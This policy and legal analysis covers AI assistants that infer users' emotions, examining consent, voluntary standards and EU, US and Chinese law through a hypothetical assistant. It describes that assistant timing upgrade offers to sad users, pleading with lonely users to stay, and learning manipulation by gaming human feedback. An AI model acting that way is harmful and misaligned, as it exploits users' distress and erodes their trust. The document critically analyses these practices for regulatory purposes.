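**A user's consent doesn't cover other people.** In voice mode, the microphone may pick up a partner arguing in the background or a child who has borrowed the phone. A user may also describe her sister's depression in detail. The assistant could analyse only the user's voice, but it would have to collect more biometric data, a stored voiceprint, to recognise her. It would be better to stop analysing tone whenever more than one person is speaking.

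A user can refuse to connect a smartwatch, but she can't ask for advice about a divorce without giving the assistant some idea of how she feels. Her feelings will affect a language model's reply whether or not she has consented. She can realistically refuse only particular uses of her mood, such as storing it, passing it to the program that schedules offers, or training on how long she stayed in the conversation.

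Consent also goes out of date. Pi and colleagues held a workshop on AI systems that adapt to people over time, and the 13 specialists who took part listed the exploitation of emotional data among the risks. Most of them worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI rather than building it, so their focus on risks is not surprising. But Pi and colleagues make a good point that the risks of such systems tend to build up gradually. A user who agreed to a gentler tone in January hasn't agreed to whatever the assistant has learned about her by June. The company should ask for consent again whenever it adds a signal or a purpose.

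### Comparing the choices a company can offer

| Choice | What it gives the user | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in | Mood estimation stays off until she agrees | One hasty "yes" may cover everything |
| Separate consent for each purpose | She can accept the slower voice and refuse timed offers | Long lists of questions encourage careless answers |
| Correction or deletion | She can change "upset" to "tired", or remove it | The assistant has already acted, and may infer the same thing again |
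| Emotion-blind setting | The assistant ignores typing rhythm and tone, and stores no mood | It still reads her words, and she loses some useful help |

Separate consent for each purpose is the most useful of these, because people's objections seem to depend on the purpose. The company needs to ask only two or three questions if it doesn't seek permission for things it shouldn't do anyway.

Each time a user corrects "upset" to "tired", she tells the company how she really felt, which is the label it needs to build a more accurate model of her. That is fine if the model only controls the slower voice. If it also schedules offers, her corrections help the company sell to her when she is sad. The company should promise not to use corrections for any purpose she has refused.

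Deleting an inferred emotion score can be nearly meaningless if the company keeps the messages behind it, because it can quickly calculate the score again from a message like "I've been crying all evening". Users who delete an inferred state should therefore also be able to delete those messages, or at least stop the company from analysing them again.

An examiner can check an emotion-blind setting by turning it on and repeating the audit's typing test. The company shouldn't promise that the assistant "won't know how you feel", because that is false whenever users state their feelings.

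### Too many notices, and purposes that consent should not cover

Some people would argue that disclosing the adaptation and asking for consent makes the help worse. The panicking caller doesn't need a paragraph about voice analysis while a scammer empties her account. Users may also see too many notices. If the assistant flagged a quarter of messages, a user who sent 20 a day would see five notices and soon stop reading them. Bakir and colleagues cite research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which found that on-screen warnings annoyed people, who increasingly ignored them.

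This is a good argument against interrupting people at every adaptation, but a much weaker one against telling them once, when they first use voice mode, and keeping a log. The single notice and the log are probably enough for adaptations that serve only the user, such as the slower voice. When the company also stands to gain, as it might when the tutor switches to easier exercises, the system should tell the user at the time.

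Others would go further and ban some purposes even with the user's consent. The case for a ban is strong for the timed offer, which works by reaching people when they are least able to judge it. Disclosure seems to weaken such influence without removing it, and the user would still have to resist the offer on every bad night. Bakir and colleagues urge regulators to put precaution ahead of innovation where emotion profiling covertly exploits people's weaknesses. They acknowledge that evidence of actual effects is lacking or unclear, so their recommendation rests more on public concern than on measured harm.

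It seems reasonable to bar companies from using inferred distress to sell things or prolong conversations, but to let users choose whether it is used for comfort and clarity. The main argument against a ban is that adults are entitled to make choices that others think unwise, and somebody might even like being offered a discount on a bad evening. But she would lose very little if companies couldn't time offers by mood, because they could send the same discount to everybody at noon. Losing the slower voice would matter more, because she would need it that evening.

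### Voluntary standards

Professional standards come fairly close to this position, though they are voluntary. The engineers' association IEEE (2024) issued IEEE 7014, a standard for systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. It covers software that identifies, responds to or simulates emotional states, and is meant to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. IEEE 7014.1 extends the standard to general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants and similar partners. IEEE's board approved this "recommended practice" on 12 February 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

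The extension matters for a product that analyzes both words and voices. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) explains that the first standard deals mainly with biometric signals such as facial expressions. Newer systems combine tone of voice with the meaning of words, and use each to correct the other. The second document would clearly cover the invented assistant.

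According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, IEEE 7014.1 makes 29 recommendations. Developers should disclose that the product is a machine and what its limits are. They should avoid manipulation, flattery and engagement tricks, and design for wellbeing rather than time in the app. They should protect the privacy of emotional and biometric data and not overstate what the system understands. The plea to stay clearly fails these standards, as would a notice that left out the classifier's error rate.

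Bakir and McStay distinguish weak empathy, in which a system senses and responds to people's states, from strong empathy, which also involves fellow-feeling and responsibility for the other person. Software can imitate strong empathy using only the weak kind. They think this can be acceptable, but not when it betrays the user's trust or is used to exploit her. A notice should therefore say that the assistant "responds to signs that you are upset", not that it "cares how you feel".

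An examiner should not count these four sources as separate endorsements, because Andrew McStay is connected to all of them. He chaired the working group behind IEEE 7014.1, belongs to the lab that promotes it, and co-wrote both the white paper and the UK survey. IEEE 7014.1 isn't one person's opinion, though, since about 70 people from many countries worked on it.

A voluntary standard matters most when somebody with bargaining power insists on it. A supplier can set conditions in its terms of use, as Hume did when its guidelines listed optimising for engagement as an unsupported use. A buyer can set them in a contract. A hospital that wanted the assistant for its patients could require the company to follow IEEE 7014.1, keep a log of every adaptation to mood, and let the hospital run paired tests with sad and calm users after each update. The contract could also include the sentence "We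 do not use these guesses to time offers", so that the company would lose the sale if it broke that promise.

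## Applying the law

A hospital can write its own conditions into a contract, but most users have to rely on the law. In the EU, the legal requirements for the assistant depend partly on which signal it uses to estimate users' emotions. Suppose the company sells three versions there: one uses typing rhythm, one uses only the words people write, and one uses the sound of their voice. All three present the upgrade offer when users seem sad and plead with lonely users to stay.

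### What counts as emotion recognition

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which is personal data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, inferring emotion from how someone types uses biometric data, but inferring it from the text does not. Voices and heartbeats also count as biometric sources.

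The definition therefore covers the versions based on typing and voice, but not the one based on words. An assistant that concludes a user is sad from her slow typing is an emotion recognition system, but one that concludes it from her message "I've been crying all evening" is not. This seems backwards, because her words are probably better evidence.

The distinction between typing rhythm and text is partly defensible, because people choose their words but not the timing of their keystrokes. This is a good reason for stricter rules on typing rhythm, but a weaker one for leaving text out altogether, since text can also reveal more than the writer intended.

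The company could exploit this gap by transcribing speech, discarding the audio and estimating emotions from the transcript. A transcript is text, so this version would probably fall outside the definition. Judging by the podcast tests, it might be almost as good at detecting sadness. A version that combined the transcript with tone of voice would still count as emotion recognition.

A company might also try to avoid the Act's rules by relabelling its estimate. The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so the company could rename its sadness score "tiredness". The European Commission warns against a similar trick, in which a company claims to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger. An examiner can check what the score predicts and how the system uses it. If the "tiredness" score rises when users report sadness, and the program that schedules offers uses it, the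 new name shouldn't matter.

The law is harder to apply when a model infers emotions implicitly. Under the guidelines, concluding that someone is happy is emotion recognition, but merely observing that she is smiling is not. A speech model that has learned to answer sad voices gently may never produce anything that looks like a conclusion. The company could argue that its model is meant for conversation, not for inferring emotions. A regulator would have a good reply if the company advertised the model as emotionally aware, but a weaker one otherwise.

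### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban exists because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, who can't easily refuse.

Customers get no such protection. In one of the European Commission's examples, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers, but not its employees' anger. The same recording contains both voices, so the call centre would have to analyse only the customer's.

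The ban could also apply to the algebra tutor. A pupil with a private subscription may use the typing version at home, but if a school requires pupils to use it, the tutor may not infer frustration from their angry bursts of typing. The guidelines make the same distinction for a language-learning app. The version based on pupils' words could still respond to "I hate this". Any tutor may switch to easier problems after five mistakes in a row, because counting mistakes doesn't involve emotions.

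The medical exception is narrow and does not cover systems that look for burnout or depression among employees or monitor their general stress. An employer that provided the assistant as a wellbeing benefit therefore couldn't use the typing version to find out who was close to burning out. This ban wouldn't stop the same employer from running sentiment analysis on everyone's emails, although data protection and employment law might.

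### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies whatever signal a system uses, so the words version can't escape it. The ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Somebody sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
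4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission says the ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the manipulation. It can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The company has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the assistant's plea to stay isn't exempt just because users can see it.

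One of the Commission's examples of manipulation closely resembles the timed offer. In it, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. But manipulation is banned only if the harm is also significant.

Suppose the upgrade costs €10 a month. In the earlier example, targeting flagged users produced about 900 more sales than choosing users at random. If those 900 buyers would not otherwise have bought the upgrade, and they keep it for a year, they lose €108,000 in total but only €120 each. A regulator can consider the number of victims, but under the guidelines the effect on individuals must always be material too. For most people, €120 probably isn't significant harm in this sense. The ban would be more likely to apply if the assistant sold loans or risky investments.

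The plea to stay might cause psychological harm, which can build up slowly. The Commission gives an example on each side of the threshold. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could meet it. A companion that is merely appealing and keeps people more engaged, but isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm, would not. Losing half an hour of sleep once is clearly not enough. Pleading every night for months with someone who is becoming isolated might be, but a regulator would need evidence about how such users fare over time.

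Companies that break this ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A narrow interpretation makes it even less likely that the ban covers the timed offer.

### Whether sadness is a vulnerability

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It also requires significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That limit may exclude the timed offer, which the ban otherwise seems to fit.

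Sadness isn't on that list, and the guidelines exclude loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them. The same reasoning seems to exclude being sad for an evening. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulation, but that ban has the extra condition.

Depression can qualify as a disability because it can be a long-term mental impairment. A company that used months of typing data to find depressed users and sell to them would therefore be much closer to breaking the law than one that responded to a user's mood on a single evening. The guidelines also suggest that targeting people by a closely related characteristic, such as the postcode of a poor area, can count as targeting the vulnerable group. By analogy, a regulator could argue that a distress score which mostly picks out people with depression targets disabled people. That argument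 would be harder to make about the invented classifier, since 72% of the people it flags aren't distressed.

### The duty to inform people

The clearest rule for the typing and voice versions is Article 50(3) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally, to inform the people exposed to it. The company is a deployer of its own assistant, and a hospital that bought the assistant for its patients would be one too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* list emotion recognition among the things people are increasingly exposed to without knowing it.

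The Commission published its guidelines on this duty on 20 July 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, companies can choose the form of the notice, such as text, an icon or a spoken announcement. The notice must be clear, easy to distinguish from the surrounding content, and given no later than the first interaction or exposure. The duty applies whether the system analyses emotions live or afterwards, for example from recordings made the night before.

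A vague sentence about using "device and usage data" to improve the service would fail, because it doesn't tell users that emotion recognition is happening. "This assistant uses emotion recognition" would probably pass, even though it omits the timed offer, which users most need to know about.

The duty also covers everyone exposed to the system, not just customers. If the voice version analyses the tone of someone in the background, the company should inform that person too, although doing so is hardly practical.

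The company has to disclose less when the system estimates users' mood from their words. It must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, but Article 50(3) doesn't require it to tell them about the mood estimates.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

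### The delayed high-risk duties

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is generally lawful, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Companies will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules for the category that includes emotion recognition now apply from 2 December 2027.

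Until December 2027, the company has to tell users that the typing version infers their emotions, but the Act doesn't require it to document how often the inferences are wrong. An examiner who wants accuracy figures before then will need another legal basis or the company's agreement.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three versions. An estimate of an identifiable user's mood is personal data even if it is wrong, and the company needs a legal basis for making it, such as consent.

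The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health but not emotion. A record that a user is sad tonight probably isn't health data, but a record that they are depressed is. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice decided that the extra protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. A year of nightly distress scores could therefore be health data, even if the company never describes the user as depressed.

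Biometric data used to identify someone is also a special category under the GDPR, but the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly. The European Commission points out that data is biometric under the GDPR only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification, which the AI Act doesn't require. Typing rhythm may be distinctive enough to meet the GDPR's definition, but the extra protection applies only when a company uses the data to identify someone. Typing rhythm used only to estimate mood is therefore biometric data under the AI Act but not special-category biometric data under the GDPR. If the company stored a voiceprint to distinguish the user from her partner, it would be processing special-category data.

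Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For special categories of personal data, it must also be explicit, unless another exception applies. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A single "yes" at sign-up that covers comforting the user, research and sales is not specific, and consent is hard to call free if refusing means losing the whole service. There is therefore already a legal case for asking about each purpose separately.

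Users also have a right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop. They don't have to give a reason or prove harm. This is probably the simplest legal tool against the timed offer, but it helps only users who know that the company times its offers.

Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

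Consumer law fits the timed offer better than the AI Act's bans do, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's current directive on unfair commercial practices restricts traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. If a user tells the assistant that her mother has died and it responds by offering an upgrade, that could well break the rule. But if the assistant only guesses from a few deletions that she is sad, the company can argue that it didn't know of any misfortune.

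On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal is not law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it is unlikely to bind the company before 2028.

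The proposal would help most with the plea to stay. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms, while the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) adds that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision". The company therefore couldn't argue that consumer law is irrelevant when a plea takes users' time and not their money.

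The proposal also covers addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) say in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would let users turn off addictive features.

The proposal would do less about the timed offer. Its ban on advertising based on profiling would cover minors and special categories of data. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising.

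A separate article would ban harmful personalised pricing if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. If the assistant raised prices for users it flagged as distressed, the company could point out that only 28% of them really are, which is far below reasonable certainty. An inaccurate classifier would therefore give the company a legal defence and a reason not to find out who was vulnerable. However, the proposal broadens the general idea of vulnerability to include personal circumstances serious enough to impair judgement, so a regulator might still challenge the practice under the general rules.

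The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain large cross-border infringements.

The table shows how EU law applies to the three versions in December 2026.

| Rule | Typing rhythm | Words only | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion recognition under the AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, if it analyses tone |
| Ban at work and in education | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies |
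| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Since August 2026 | None | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | From December 2027 | None for emotion recognition | From December 2027 |
| Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Apply if harm is significant | Same | Same |
| GDPR | Applies; stricter if scores reveal health | Same | Same, and stricter for stored voiceprints |
| Consumer law | Applies | Applies | Applies |

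### The United States and China

The main federal tool in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is easier to prove. If the company promises "We do not use these guesses to time offers" and then uses them that way, the promise is false whatever signal the guesses are based on. To show that the timed offer is unfair, the FTC would have to prove that it causes substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it. Small overpayments by many people can add up to substantial injury, so this test may suit the timed offer better than the AI Act's does.

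In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they monitor harm. The orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

Some states regulate companion chatbots, generally according to what the software does and not which signal it reads. New York's law covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 has similar requirements and lets injured users sue. Connecticut has also passed a law, SB 5, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). As enacted in 2025, the New York and California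 laws do not specifically ban timing offers to a user's mood or pleading with adults to stay.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer. It restricts companies from using what a user types to decide whether to show her an advert, but it exempts adverts for the chatbot itself, such as the assistant's upgrade offer.

Laws on neural data are unlikely to help. California and Colorado gave such data extra protection in 2024, but the term refers to measurements of nervous system activity. California's definition excludes information that a company infers from other kinds of data, so a mood estimated from a user's typing or words doesn't count as neural data there.

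In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. They addressed the plea to stay more directly than any of the American laws above. The draft barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required them to stop promptly when a user asked to end the session. An examiner working in China should check the final wording, which may differ from the draft.

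### When the law requires systems to detect distress

The same Chinese draft directed providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotion or addiction. A company would have to infer emotions to comply. New York's and California's laws also require companies to respond to users' suicidal thoughts, so companies must first notice those thoughts. Meanwhile, European law restricts some kinds of emotion inference and gives extra protection to the results.

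The conflict is smaller than it looks for New York and California, because their laws concern what users express. The assistant can respond to "I don't want to be here any more" without analysing typing rhythm. The EU's definition of emotion recognition also excludes a detector that uses only the words of a message. This distinction between text and biometrics is useful here, although it is hard to defend in the case of the timed offer.

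Data protection is a bigger problem. A record that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts is health data, so the company usually needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process it. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people who type to an assistant are capable. A company that copied its New York protocol to Europe and stored every alert could therefore have a weak legal justification, despite its good purpose.

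The number of false alarms makes storage more worrying. Suppose 2,000 of the company's million users express suicidal thoughts in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,800 people correctly and 9,980 incorrectly. Showing all of them a helpline number does little harm, but permanently recording that nearly 10,000 people may be suicidal, when they aren't, could do a lot.

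Memory raises the same problem in the proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, they also couldn't reuse information from a child's earlier conversations, since remembering that a child was lonely, for example, can deepen the child's attachment. The proposal makes an exception where memory is necessary for safety, because a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts may miss a danger the next day.

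Roeingh also points out that the relevant article doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. This omission is serious because a company could remove a pleading message from its design documents and still reward the model for long conversations.

The best way to reconcile these duties is probably to restrict how companies may use distress estimates, as well as whether they may make them. A company can use a list of dependent users to offer them help, but it would also want that list for selling to them. The GDPR already limits the reuse of data for incompatible purposes. The company could show the helpline number, delete the alert soon afterwards and keep it away from the programs that schedule offers or train the model. An examiner can test this by sending messages that trigger the safety alert and checking whether the offers change.

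The Digital Fairness Act proposal avoids creating another conflict of this kind because it would not require traders to process extra personal data to work out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also lets a company remain unaware of a customer's age or vulnerability when that is profitable.

### What outsiders can demand

No general law gives a private auditor the right to inspect the assistant, so auditors usually need a contract, the company's permission or a regulator's help. Users in the EU can get some of the evidence themselves by asking for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. The copy should include any stored emotion estimates, and the company normally has a month to respond.

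An auditor could recruit 50 volunteers to keep mood diaries for a few weeks and then request the data a company holds on them. Comparing the diaries with the company's stored emotion scores would show roughly how often its estimates were right, without its cooperation. The company might withhold some details as trade secrets, and it would have nothing to hand over if its model inferred emotions implicitly and stored no scores.

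The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data, but mainly from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The assistant has one million users, and a chatbot used for private conversations may not count as a platform.

Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. Authorities can also investigate transparency breaches on their own initiative, according to McCann FitzGerald. For high-risk systems, the Act lets them demand documentation and training data, and in some circumstances source code. An outside auditor who finds that a system makes more offers to sad personas than to calm ones should therefore send the paired conversations to a regulator, which can ask for the records that explain the difference.

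### What authorities have enforced

The closest case so far predates the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded service calls. The bank had not properly informed customers and had no valid legal basis for the analysis. The AI Act's workplace ban doesn't cover this kind of customer monitoring, but it can still be unlawful under data protection law.

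Cases about companion apps have mostly concerned problems other than covert adaptation to users' emotions. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks. Mills also lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms and a complaint to the FTC. Settlements don't establish what the law requires, and neither does a complaint, which only requests action.

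No published decision seems to have applied the AI Act to covert emotional adaptation yet. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition is only four months old. It is probably the easiest rule to enforce first, because a regulator has to show only that the system infers emotions from biometric data and that nobody told the user.
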